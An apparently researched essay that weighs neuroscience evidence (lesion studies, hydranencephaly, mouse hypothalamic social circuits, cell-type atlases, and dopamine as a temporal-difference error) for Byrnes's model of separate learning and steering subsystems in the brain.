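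The cortex can also influence the escape. *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes* lists three cortical areas, including the visual cortex, whose signals to the colliculus regulate parts of the behavior. However, Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014) found in *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses* that the visual cortex changes how strongly the colliculus responds but not which shapes it responds to. The review *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports that stimulating the colliculus triggers defensive behavior and damaging it impairs that behavior. So the colliculus seems able to recognize the threat without the cortex, as Byrnes's model requires.

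### Why the steering subsystem needs its own senses

An adult mouse's visual cortex can presumably also represent a growing dark shape, but Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have used that representation to trigger an innate escape.

1. An innate reaction needs a built-in connection between the cells that detect something and the cells that produce the response.
2. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the cells that end up representing a growing dark shape depend on the animal's experience and on chance. Perhaps no cells will represent it at all.
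3. The genome can't specify a connection from those cells, because nothing marks them out in advance.
4. The detector must therefore be somewhere else, in a circuit where the genome determines what the cells respond to.

This is the same problem as copying one animal's trained weights into another animal with different random wiring. Byrnes concludes that each sense generally needs two processing systems, one for learning and one for innate reactions.

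| Sense | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Visual cortex | Superior colliculus |
| Taste | Gustatory cortex | Gustatory nucleus of the medulla |
| Smell | Piriform cortex, amygdala and other areas | Apparently a direct route through the "necklace glomeruli" |

David Linden, in his book *The Accidental Mind*, treats this duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes thinks it's good design, and says he would certainly give an AGI two sensory systems.

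His argument is valid, but its second step assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, which is the claim in dispute. Having two visual systems is therefore only weak evidence for his model. Speed is a simpler explanation. Marblestone notes that the colliculus lets an animal react before the cortex has finished processing what it sees. Speed seems a less convincing reason for a second taste system, since a quarter of a second rarely matters when tasting.

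The genome also roughly determines which part of the visual cortex will receive signals from overhead, because the retina is mapped onto the cortex in an orderly way. Evolution could have connected that part to a crude alarm for any sudden change, but the alarm would also go off when a disc merely darkened, and Yilmaz and Meister's mice did not flee quickly from a darkening disc. A more selective alarm would need cortical cells already tuned to growing dark shapes, which Byrnes says don't exist before learning.

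### Which cells produce which drives

Escape is a direct reaction, whereas drives also have to motivate an animal to learn. Chen and Macosko report that stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can cause thirst, itching, nausea, a feeling of being short of air, or something like the experience of social isolation. Other cell groups in the hypothalamus control hunger and fullness. Marblestone adds that David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit there that controls when mice mate. Some of this evidence comes from outside the steering subsystem. For example, the study that Chen and Macosko cite on feeling short of air examined sensory cells of the vagus nerve, whose cell bodies lie outside the brain.

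In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied social drive by separating adult sister mice that had been living together and keeping each one alone for up to five days. When the sisters met again, they spent more time together than usual, and the increase was greater after a longer separation. All six strains of mouse showed this effect, but some much more strongly than others. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days, much as a meal satisfies hunger.

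The researchers used a tiny implanted microscope to record activity in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. One group of cells was active while a mouse was alone and became inactive when it had company. Another group showed the opposite pattern. The researchers then switched the cells on or off with light.

| Cells | What the researchers did | What the mice did |
|---|---|---|
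| Active when alone | Switched on in mice with company | Sought more contact, and avoided the place where the cells had been switched on |
| Active when alone | Switched off in isolated mice | Sought less contact after isolation |
| Active on reunion | Switched on in isolated mice | Sought less contact, and in a separate test preferred the place where the cells were switched on |
| Active on reunion | Switched off during reunion | Did not seek more contact |

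The first group therefore behaves as a drive should, because its activity is unpleasant and makes a mouse look for company. Stimulating its connections to the habenula, a region that processes unpleasant experiences, made mice avoid a place but didn't affect how sociable they were. Stimulating its connections to another part of the hypothalamus made them eat less without seeming to bother them. The last row of the table fits this account less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the cells, or that the brain has other ways of registering that the mouse has had enough company.

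Mice judge whether they have company largely by touch. Sisters separated by a perforated divider could hear and smell each other but not touch, and they later sought about as much extra contact as fully isolated mice. Liu and colleagues also had isolated mice run through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 runs, the mice sought less contact, while running through a bare tunnel had no such effect. In small samples, the cloth silenced more than 90% of the 15 "alone" cells recorded and activated about 35% of the 27 "reunion" cells.

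The cloth tunnel is the best evidence here for Byrnes's view of the steering subsystem. A mouse surely learns to tell its sister from a piece of cloth, but the cloth still partly satisfied the drive. This suggests that the circuit relies on gentle touch, a crude cue that normally comes from other mice.

The study doesn't rule out a role for learning. The mice were adults that had spent their lives with other mice, and the "alone" cells receive input from 12 areas, including parts of the cortex and hippocampus. The results also may not apply to all mice. One of the less sociable strains showed no preference for the cloth tunnel, and the main experiments used only females. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025), working in another laboratory, found in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* that the effects of isolation depend on sex and context.

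### Stimulating the human brain

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain, for instance to treat Parkinson's disease. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair, shame, extreme generosity or déjà vu. These cases show that complex human feelings can begin with a signal deep in the brain, as we would expect if the steering subsystem contained social drives.

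The stimulation cases don't show that the stimulated regions produce the feelings on their own. Someone who feels shame usually has some idea of what other people think of them, and in Byrnes's model that idea is in the cortex. An electric current also affects fibers that pass near the electrode. In the déjà vu case, the stimulation reached the fornix, a bundle of fibers that carries signals from the hippocampus, so the experience may have come from a memory system that Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. The generosity cases involved people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system and often requires drugs that act on it. We can't tell from a handful of unusual patients how often stimulation has these effects, or whether it would have them in healthy people.

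### What the number of cell types shows

Neuroscientists used to expect the cortex to have an especially rich variety of cells. Richard Masland, who studied the retina, estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types. In December 2023, a network of researchers published a map of the whole mouse brain in ten papers in *Nature*. They had spent six years on the work and sorted 32 million cells into more than 5,300 types, according to *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain* (Siegel, 2023). To make such maps, researchers measure which genes are active in each cell, group cells with similar patterns, and locate each group in the brain.

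In the mouse brain, the greatest variety of cell types is in deep areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Hongkui Zeng, one of the researchers, told The Scientist in *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain* that her team had expected other regions to resemble the cortex but found them very different. Most small divisions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own cell types, whereas in the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum the same few types recur with modest local variations.

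Chen and Macosko relate the number of cell types in a brain region, T, to its number of neurons, N, by a power law, T = cN^α, where c is a constant. The exponent α determines how quickly new types appear as regions get larger. They say it is below 1 for learning areas and above 1 for steering areas, but they give no fitted value for either in the text.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.3 in learning areas and 1.2 in steering areas. A learning area with ten times as many neurons as another would have about twice as many neuron types (10^0.3). A steering area with ten times as many neurons as another would have about 16 times as many types (10^1.2), so each type would have fewer cells on average. This growth in types can't continue indefinitely, because there can't be more types than neurons.

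Their explanation is that a learning area gains capacity from extra copies of the same cells, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without inventing new parts, while a steering area gains new functions when evolution adds cells for particular jobs. They note that the cortex in the human lineage doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mostly because the same kinds of cells multiplied. But they compared neuron numbers and cell types between regions of the mouse brain, which isn't direct evidence of how brains evolved.

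Innate circuits probably need many cell types, because the genome can build a specific connection between two cells only if something distinguishes them from their neighbors, such as differences in which genes are active. The retina, for example, has dozens of cell types, many of which compute one particular feature of the scene. Most cells in the cortex are not individually distinguished in this way, so it would be hard for the genome to target the ones that will represent a hawk.

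However, an area with many cell types may still learn a lot. Genes can determine which cells connect while experience adjusts the strength of the connections. An area might also need many types because it learns many things in different ways. An area with few types, or with a uniform design, may still have innate knowledge. The thalamus is an awkward case because it is among the diverse regions, but Chen and Macosko don't assign it to either subsystem.

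Counts of cell types can also mislead. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* found that white matter, which consists mostly of nerve fibers, contained 61% as much diversity of cell types as the entire cerebral cortex. Diversity alone therefore doesn't show that a region contains innate drives. The boundary between two types is also partly a choice, especially where gene activity varies gradually.

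The atlases make it more likely that the genome builds the hypothalamus and brainstem in much finer detail than the cortex. They are fairly strong evidence because researchers didn't collect the data to test Byrnes's model. Chen and Macosko's interpretation is less independent because Byrnes helped them write it, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared since February 2026. To find out how much each area learns, researchers would have to measure how its connections change with experience, which a map of gene activity in adult mice doesn't record.

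## What animals and children without a cortex can do

For more than a century, physiologists have removed parts of animals' brains and observed what the animals could still do. These experiments can test the two-subsystem model in a way that maps of cell types can't. If the model is right, an animal that loses much of its learning subsystem should keep its innate reactions and drives, because those come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, but struggle with anything that depends on learned knowledge.

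### What each operation removes

None of the usual operations removes one subsystem and leaves the other intact. A decorticate animal lacks a cerebral cortex but still has a striatum and cerebellum, which also count as part of the learning subsystem. In a decerebrate animal, a cut across the upper brainstem disconnects the forebrain from everything below it. This comes closer to a brainstem working alone, but the cut also disconnects the hypothalamus, one of the two main parts of the steering subsystem, and leaves the cerebellum attached.

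Some researchers have removed the striatum as well as the cortex but left the hypothalamus connected. In *EEG and behavioral studies of chronic cats without neocortex and striatum*, Villablanca and Marcus call such animals "diencephalic", after the region that contains the thalamus and hypothalamus.

| Animal | Learning tissue still at work | Steering tissue still at work | What the model predicts |
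|---|---|---|---|
| Decorticate | Striatum, cerebellum, sometimes the hippocampus | Nearly all | Drives and innate reactions, some learning from reward, little knowledge of the world |
| Without cortex or striatum | Cerebellum | Most | Drives and innate reactions, hardly any learning from reward |
| Decerebrate | Cerebellum | Brainstem below the cut | Reflexes such as swallowing, weak or missing drives, hardly any learning from reward |

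The predictions follow from which subsystem the model assigns each structure to, but they are only approximate. For example, the striatum gets most of its input from the cortex, so even an undamaged striatum may learn poorly in an animal without a cortex.

### What adult animals can still do

In 1892, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz described a dog that survived for many months after he removed its cerebral hemispheres. It walked, slept and woke, swallowed food, and snapped when someone handled it roughly, but it gave no sign of recognizing people. Goltz had also removed a good deal of tissue beneath the cortex, so the missing cortex may not explain everything the dog couldn't do.

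Later researchers made cleaner lesions, mostly in rats. Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) reviews this work, relying mainly on a study by Ian Whishaw. After recovering, decorticate rats stand, climb, swim, groom, eat, defend themselves and sleep in normal postures. A casual observer wouldn't notice anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage, although an expert could tell from their posture and movements. Tony Prescott's *Control architecture in mammals and robots* adds that a decorticate rat gets hungry, looks for food and eats it, so it keeps the drive to eat as well as the ability to chew and swallow.

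According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, rats without most of their neocortex still feed, groom, swim and fight, but often at the wrong time or in the wrong place. This is roughly what the model predicts, since an animal has to learn which places are safe and when food is likely to appear.

A healthy partner can also make a decorticate animal look more capable than it is. Decorticate rats of either sex can mate with normal rats. But Whishaw and Kolb (1985), in *The mating movements of male decorticate rats*, found that although many of the male's movements were normal, his success depended heavily on the female controlling the approaches. The lower parts of his brain could produce the mating movements, but much of the adjustment to the situation came from the female.

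Decorticate rats can learn, too. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem*, a review, describes an experiment by David Oakley in which rats had to choose between two doors to get food. Rats that had lost 98.8% of their neocortex needed no more trials than normal rats to complete the preliminary training. Merker reports that decorticate rats do as well as normal rats on several other learning tests. These results are consistent with the model because the rats still had a striatum. The 2025 review concludes that rats can learn simple links between a cue and a response without a cortex, but need one to learn about places and contexts.

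### A skill the cortex teaches and then leaves alone

An adult rat whose cortex has been surgically removed may still do things that the cortex helped it learn. Kawai and colleagues demonstrated this in 2015 in Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard.

Ölveczky's team rewarded rats for pressing a lever and then pressing it again 700 milliseconds later. With practice, each rat settled on its own peculiar sequence of movements, which it repeated with little variation. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex, the part of the cortex most closely involved in controlling movement. Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) reports that the rats performed the task just as they had before. Ölveczky said his team was "very puzzled", because they had all expected the learned skill to depend on the motor cortex. Rats did, however, need the motor cortex to acquire the skill. BrainFacts' *Brain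 Mechanisms of Skill Learning* concludes that one or more areas beneath the cortex must have changed during training and stored the skill.

The striatum is a likely candidate. It receives signals from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky silenced each input separately in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (2022).

| Input to the striatum | Effect on learning the skill | Effect on performing it after training |
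|---|---|---|
| From the motor cortex | Rats needed it to learn | Silencing it had no effect |
| From the thalamus | Rats could not relearn the skill without it | Silencing it made rats go back to pressing the lever the way untrained rats do |

So the cortex seems to train the striatum, which can then produce the learned behavior without the cortex as long as it still gets information from the thalamus. This is consistent with Byrnes's model, which puts the cortex and the striatum in the same subsystem. But it means that a behavior can survive the loss of the cortex without being innate.

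The result doesn't apply to every skill. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, also from 2015, describes animals that had learned to reach for a food pellet. When the researchers used light to switch off the cortex briefly, the animals could neither start the reach nor carry it out properly. One explanation is that the lever task requires learning an interval, while reaching requires learning an exact location. This fits one of Kawai's rats, which, unlike the others, made precise movements toward the lever and performed worse after the lesion. The experiments also differ in that a rat has time to adjust after surgery, but not when light suddenly switches off its cortex.

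Rats may also need the motor cortex when something goes wrong. In another experiment, rats with motor cortex lesions ran an obstacle course as well as other rats on many measures, but they coped badly when an obstacle unexpectedly collapsed. This impairment could easily go unnoticed in a quiet cage.

### Animals that grew up without a cortex

Researchers can rule out the possibility that the cortex trained the rest of the brain by removing it soon after birth, before the animal has learned much with it. In a 1981 study, Bryan Kolb and Ian Whishaw compared rats that lost their cortex in infancy with rats that lost it as adults. The two groups had comparable losses in learned behavior and in species-typical behavior, which nearly every rat shows, such as grooming. Growing up with a cortex had therefore given the adults little lasting advantage on these tests, and the younger rats' brains had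 not reorganized to make up for the loss.

Merker reports that female rats whose cortex was removed when they were newborns can still raise pups to maturity, although their care is deficient in some respects. In 1976, researchers in Gothenburg described cats that had lost the cortex on both sides as newborns. As adults, the cats ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately, and the females mated and cared for their young. The cats also used sight and touch to find their way around, and two learned to use visual cues to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze.

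This is the best lesion evidence for the steering half of the model. Parenting is a complicated behavior with an obvious motive, and these animals managed the basics without a working cortex after their first days of life. However, the striatum may have helped, and the cats could still learn, as the visual maze showed.

Rats also play without a cortex. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994), Jaak Panksepp and colleagues studied young rats that had lost their cortex as newborns. In *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats* (1992), Pellis and colleagues found that decorticate rats attacked their playmates as often as normal rats did and were just as likely to defend themselves. But between 25 and 40 days of age, when rats play the most, one rat ended up on its back with the other standing over it only half as often. This was because the decorticates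 defended themselves the way adult rats do, which makes it less likely that either animal ends up on its back.

As Byrnes would expect, the wish to play therefore seems not to depend on the cortex. The way young rats defend themselves is harder for him to explain. If a style of defense is typical of young rats and disappears without a cortex, either rats learn it very early or the cortex contributes something innate to it. A cortex that had learned from scratch could still affect how a rat defends itself, for instance by helping it predict what its partner will do, but these results don't favor that explanation over an innate contribution.

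### When little more than the brainstem is left

Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren studied decerebrate rats in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness* (1978). These rats don't look for food, so the researchers fed them and tested their appetite by putting a sweet liquid into their mouths. The rats accepted more of it when short of food than when recently fed. The brainstem below the cut could therefore detect whether the body needed food and adjust how much the rat swallowed, even without the hypothalamus.

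Grill and Norgren then gave decerebrate rats a particular taste and made them ill afterward. Normal rats learn to refuse a taste that is followed by illness, a response called bait shyness. The decerebrate rats kept swallowing it.

These results are consistent with the model's division between learning and steering, since the innate control of swallowing survived and the learning did not, but they don't show where that division lies. The operation had disconnected the cortex, striatum, amygdala and hypothalamus all at once, and the rats might have needed any of them to learn the aversion. If the hypothalamus is essential, for example, the rats' failure to learn doesn't show that the brainstem circuits couldn't learn.

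Some experiments by Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély in the 1970s do not fit the model easily. They removed most of the forebrain above the thalamus in rats, including the cortex and much or all of the striatum, and called the animals "thalamic rats". Whenever a rat made a certain simple movement, the researchers electrically stimulated its hypothalamus, which normal rats find rewarding. The thalamic rats learned to make the movement more often.

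Stimulating the hypothalamus acted as a reward, which fits the model. But if the cortex and striatum handle learning from reward, it isn't clear which part of these rats' brains did the learning. A surviving piece of the striatum might have been enough. The cerebellum also remained and can learn some simple movements, although Byrnes's account doesn't make it the main place for learning from reward. If neither was responsible, some circuit in the steering subsystem must be able to strengthen whatever action came before a reward. Byrnes's example of lasting change in that subsystem, the circuit that counts the fights a mouse has won, only adjusts one built-in tendency. Learning to repeat an arbitrary movement because it is rewarded is much closer to what he means by a learning algorithm.

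The rats learned only a simple movement, which is not evidence of planning or of understanding a new place. Huston and Borbély's result is therefore a problem for a strict version of the model, in which all learning from reward happens in one subsystem, but a much smaller problem for the claim that most of it does.

### Children with hydranencephaly

These experiments would be unethical on people, but a rare condition called hydranencephaly has a similar effect. The cerebral hemispheres are completely or almost completely absent, and a membranous sac takes their place (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, *Hydranencephaly*, 2014). One cause is a stroke in the womb, after which the body absorbs the damaged tissue and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. A brain scan that Merker reproduces shows an intact brainstem and cerebellum, with a few remnants of cortex above them.

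A newborn with hydranencephaly may seem healthy at first. Merker notes that doctors sometimes discover the condition only after several months, when the baby fails to develop as expected. This fits the evidence that newborns rely mostly on structures below the cortex.

In 1999, the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues published a study of four such children, whom they had examined at home. They judged all four conscious by the usual standards of neurological examination, although doctors have often assumed that these children are in a vegetative state, awake but unaware of anything. In *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, the ethicist Andersson (2020) writes that the children interacted socially and seemed capable of both joy and suffering. Their emotional reactions to particular people and events are relevant to the two-subsystem model whether or not they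 were conscious.

To find more cases, Merker joined an online support group for parents, read more than 26,000 of its messages and kept about 1,200 that described the children's behavior. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children were between 10 months and 5 years old. They smiled, laughed, cried, and had favorite toys and tunes. An adult they knew could gradually bring them from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some made noise on purpose by kicking trinkets that hung in a frame.

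*Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) followed this up with an online survey of 108 caregivers. Between 88 and 95 of them answered each of the following questions.

| Question about the child | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 96% |
| Can hear? | 93% |
| Smiles? | 89% |
| Recognizes certain voices? | 88% |
| Reacts to the lights going on or off? | 77% |
| Expects particular events, such as a TV program? | 37% |
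| Uses switches on purpose? | 31% |
| Reaches for objects? | 26% |
| Says any words and uses them meaningfully? | 14% |

Most caregivers reported reactions and emotional expressions, and only a minority reported skills, expectations or language. The model predicts this pattern, but physical disability is a simpler explanation for part of it. These children usually have severe movement problems, and many see poorly, so a child might want a toy and know where it is without being able to reach for it. It is harder to explain how a child with only innate reactions could recognize voices. Children aren't born knowing a grandmother's voice, except perhaps from hearing it in the womb, so something in these children's brains must have learned it.

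### Reasons for caution about the children

Hydranencephaly rarely removes the whole cortex. The most common remnants are at the back of the brain (where visual areas lie), along the midline, and on the underside of the temporal lobes. Aleman and Merker argue that these remnants don't explain what the children can do. If they did, the children should see well and hear badly, because the auditory cortex hardly ever survives. But nearly all of them can hear, and many have trouble seeing. The auditory pathways in the brainstem are intact, but the condition often damages the optic nerve.

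This is a good argument about hearing, but it doesn't cover emotion. Merker says the surviving midline tissue can extend into the medial frontal cortex, which has close links to the brainstem areas involved in motivation. Some of this tissue is probably dead or disconnected, but nobody checked that for each child in the survey. A case that the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926 avoids this problem. The girl had no brain tissue above the thalamus, and her thalamus didn't work either. Gamper filmed her, and Merker reports that she smiled as other babies do. Smiling, at least, doesn't seem to require any cortex.

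The children in these studies also may not be typical. The survey recruited from a support group and a website with about 200 families between them, and only about half took part. Aleman and Merker say they have no reason to think their sample unrepresentative, but parents whose children never respond may be less inclined to answer 408 questions about them. Aleman and Merker also mention a woman with hydranencephaly who lived in an institution and did seem to be in a vegetative state. They suggest that these abilities may need constant loving care to develop, but she may also have had more brain damage, or families may be more likely to keep responsive children at home.

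Some children with hydranencephaly can move, and some people with the condition survive into adulthood, although *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) describes them as unable to move and unlikely to live long. Merker saw children kick and turn toward sounds, and the oldest of the 357 people whose survival he and Aleman traced was 35. McAbee, Chan and Erde (2000), in *Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly*, had already found survival of up to 19 years, even in people with no detectable electrical activity in the upper brain.

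Finally, the survey depends on how parents interpret what they see. Aleman and Merker looked for exaggeration by checking questions where a wishful parent could easily have said yes. Only 9% said they had ever seen their child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt, and only 26% said their child gave hugs or kisses, so the parents weren't simply claiming every ability they hoped to see. But honest parents can still read too much into behavior such as a smile. The researchers were also generous in places. They counted an ability as typical only if at least 75% of caregivers reported it, yet their summary includes responding to one's own name, which only 66% reported.

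Strangers can make the opposite mistake. When caregivers described how their child told strangers from family, 60% of the written answers mentioned the child holding back, avoiding the stranger or becoming upset. A doctor who first meets such a child in a hospital might well conclude that the child doesn't respond to anything.

### What the missing cortex might have contained

The case for subcortical control of basic behavior is strong because it rests on stimulation studies as well as lesion studies. Merker points out that in intact animals, stimulating the midbrain and the region around the hypothalamus produces the most complete and natural behavior, such as exploring, eating or defending. Stimulating higher or lower areas tends to produce only fragments of behavior. These same midbrain and hypothalamic areas survive in animals that can still perform whole behaviors without a cortex.

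These cases don't show that the cortex learns from scratch. Suppose one rat is born with no knowledge in its cortex, and another with a cortex that already recognizes some dangerous places. If a surgeon removes both cortices at birth, the two rats may grow up to behave exactly the same way. They would eat, groom, play and raise young, and neither would avoid the dangerous places. To tell the rats apart, a researcher would have to study each cortex before it was removed and before it had learned anything.

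A rat without a cortex still looks for food or a playmate, so those motives don't need the cortex. But when a motive seems to be missing, the animal may only have lost the knowledge it needs to act on it, so we can't conclude that the motive came from the cortex. For example, Byrnes claims that even a concern for justice traces back to the steering subsystem. A child with hydranencephaly who can't understand speech or follow what other people are doing has no way to show such a concern, whether or not the brainstem supplies the drive behind it.

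## Reward, critic and actor in the brain's circuits

A rat without a cortex still looks for food, but a rat needs more than hunger to learn which lever to press or which way to turn in a maze. Rewards have to change what it does next time. A standard engineering method for this is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Many neuroscientists think the brain does something similar.

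### The algorithm, with a light and some juice

Let V(s) be the critic's estimate of future reward in situation s. Suppose the animal moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way. The reward prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. V(s) is the old estimate, and r + γV(s′) is a better-informed one made a moment later. If δ is positive, things are going better than the critic expected.

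After each error δ, the critic updates its estimate with V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. The actor stores a number h(s, a) for how strongly it tends to take action a in situation s, and updates it with h(s, a) ← h(s, a) + βδ. The learning rates α and β scale these changes.

Now suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, then there is a pause, and then the animal gets juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, so there is no discounting. V(light) and V(pause) start at 0. The value before the light stays at 0, because nothing tells the animal that the light is coming. There are three errors in each trial:

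- When the light comes on, δ = V(light) − 0.
- When the pause begins, δ = V(pause) − V(light), which changes V(light).
- When the juice is due, δ = r − V(pause), which changes V(pause).

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the pause | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
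| 6 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 7 (no juice) | 0.89 | 0.09 | −0.98 |

On the first trial, the juice is a complete surprise and raises V(pause) to 0.5. On the second, the pause is worth more than the light that came before it, so V(light) rises to 0.25. By the sixth trial, most of the error occurs at the light and almost none at the juice. Learning changes when the errors occur, but they still add up to 1 in each rewarded trial, apart from rounding, because the juice is always one unit better than what the animal expected before the light.

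On trial 7 the juice doesn't come, and the strongly negative error cuts V(pause) in half. V(light) doesn't start to fall until the next trial, because negative errors, like positive ones, move back one step per trial.

The same process helps the actor. Once a rat's critic has learned that a corridor in a maze is a dead end, the error occurs when the rat turns into it, many steps before the end, so the actor can learn to avoid that turn.

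### Dopamine neurons as carriers of the error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger. The dopamine neurons that matter here are in two areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and send fibers to the striatum, the frontal cortex and other areas. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that these neurons broadcast δ.

Their main evidence came from recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, the burst came after the light instead of after the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual at exactly the time it was due, more than a second after the light. These responses closely match the pattern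 in trials 1, 6 and 7. When the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons again fired a burst after it.

These recordings show that the firing resembles the error, but the firing might not cause any learning. Schultz and colleagues also described some interventions. Rats press bars to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often in preference to food and sex. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors take longer to learn to press a bar for food. But an electrode also excites other fibers, and a drug can slow an animal down for reasons unrelated to learning.

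A better test uses an effect called blocking. A rat learns that one cue predicts food, and then the experimenter adds a second cue alongside the first. The rat learns almost nothing about the second cue. Temporal-difference learning explains this because the first cue already predicts the food, so δ is close to zero. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats then did learn about the second cue. This is much stronger evidence than the recordings, because an artificial burst had the effect that the theory predicts for a real error.

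The theory only works if the brain keeps track of time. If a rat's brain represented the light with a single value, it couldn't predict both that juice was coming and when. Schultz and colleagues therefore gave each moment after the light its own adjustable weight, and admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain does this. That leaves modelers a lot of freedom in how they represent time, which matters when rivals challenge the theory.

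### Looking for the critic and the actor in the striatum

One of the first proposals about where the critic and actor are came from Houk, Adams and Barto in 1995. Neuroscientists often describe the critic as the ventral (lower) part of the striatum and the actor as the dorsal (upper) part, but this was not their proposal. As Joel, Niv and Ruppin (2002), in *Actor–critic models of the basal ganglia*, explain, Houk and his colleagues put the critic in small patches of the striatum called striosomes and the actor in the surrounding tissue, the matrix. In their model, dopamine neurons compute the error from three inputs:

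- The striosomes excite them briefly through another nucleus, which supplies the new prediction, V(s′).
- The striosomes also inhibit them directly and for longer, which subtracts the old prediction, V(s).
- The lateral hypothalamus excites them when the animal gets a primary reward, which supplies r.

This matches the equation elegantly, but the inhibition in the model is slow and long-lasting, so it can't produce a dip at the exact moment when juice fails to arrive. Later models fixed this by adding striatal cells that are active at different times or for different durations. Joel and colleagues concluded that attempts to build the critic from these circuits relied on assumptions that conflict with the known anatomy.

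*Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* (O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues, 2004) provided evidence for the ventral and dorsal version from a brain-scanning experiment. People chose between two patterns on a screen, one followed by fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30% of the time. In a second task, a computer made the choice and people only reported what it had chosen. Both tasks require a critic, but only the first requires an actor that learns which pattern to choose. The researchers calculated the prediction error for each trial and found brain activity that correlated with it in the ventral striatum in both tasks, but in part of the dorsal striatum only when people chose for themselves.

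This result matches the theory's prediction, but it is correlational. It shows where activity follows the error, but the brain may store values or select actions elsewhere. The scanner also couldn't distinguish striosomes from matrix, so the result can't be used to choose between the two proposals.

In *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007), Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues tested the division by temporarily disabling each part of the striatum in rats. The rats had to choose an arm of a Y-shaped maze by smell. Over three training sessions, some rats received a drug that silences neurons, and others received a drug that blocks a common form of change in the connections between neurons. The researchers then tested the rats without drugs.

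| Treatment during training | Result in the drug-free test |
|---|---|
| Ventral striatum silenced | Rats were still impaired |
| Change blocked in ventral striatum | Rats were impaired |
| Dorsal striatum silenced | Rats did well, after performing near chance during training |
| Change blocked in dorsal striatum | No impairment |

In the third row, rats with the dorsal striatum silenced got only 54% of their choices right in the last training session. Surprisingly, they got 83% right when tested without the drug. They matched the control rats from the first five trials, so they had already learned the task during training, even though they couldn't perform it then. The ventral striatum seems necessary for learning, as a critic should be, but the dorsal striatum doesn't behave like an actor that learns from δ. Atallah and colleagues suggested that the ventral part is more like a director,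 which learns what to do and directs the dorsal part to do it.

Their experiment gives better evidence about cause than the brain scans do, but it involved only one simple task and the central part of the dorsal striatum. Silencing the dorsal striatum after training also had only a small effect, so they suspected that some other area, perhaps the cortex, had taken over. But in the lever-pressing experiments from Ölveczky's laboratory, rats seemed to keep depending on the striatum after training, so different skills may well end up in different brain areas.

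Byrnes's version puts the critic in the striatum and treats the cortex as roughly the actor and the world model combined. Doubts about whether the dorsal striatum is the actor therefore don't weaken his model much. He has said he leaves most of his views on the basal ganglia unpublished because they might help people build AGI without making it safer. That may be a sensible precaution, but it makes this part of his model harder for others to check.

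### Doya's three kinds of learning

The neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed a larger scheme in 1999 and 2000 that includes the striatum and matches three kinds of learning to three parts of the brain. *The super-learning hypothesis* (Caligiore, Miall and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the scheme and uses riding a bicycle as an example.

| Kind of learning | Feedback the learner receives | Example on a bicycle | Main location, according to Doya |
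|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | None; it picks up regularities in its input | Noticing that speed goes with staying upright | Cortex |
| Supervised | What the output should have been | A correction at every moment for the neurons that control balance | Cerebellum |
| Reinforcement | Only how good or bad the result was | Falling off hurts | Basal ganglia |

The evidence differs by location. For the basal ganglia, it comes mainly from the dopamine research. For the cerebellum, it is mainly physiological. Incoming fibers called climbing fibers seem to carry an error signal, which weakens connections that were active at the wrong time. For the cortex, Caligiore and colleagues cite circuits whose layout seems suited to sorting signals into categories, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that blocks learning would provide.

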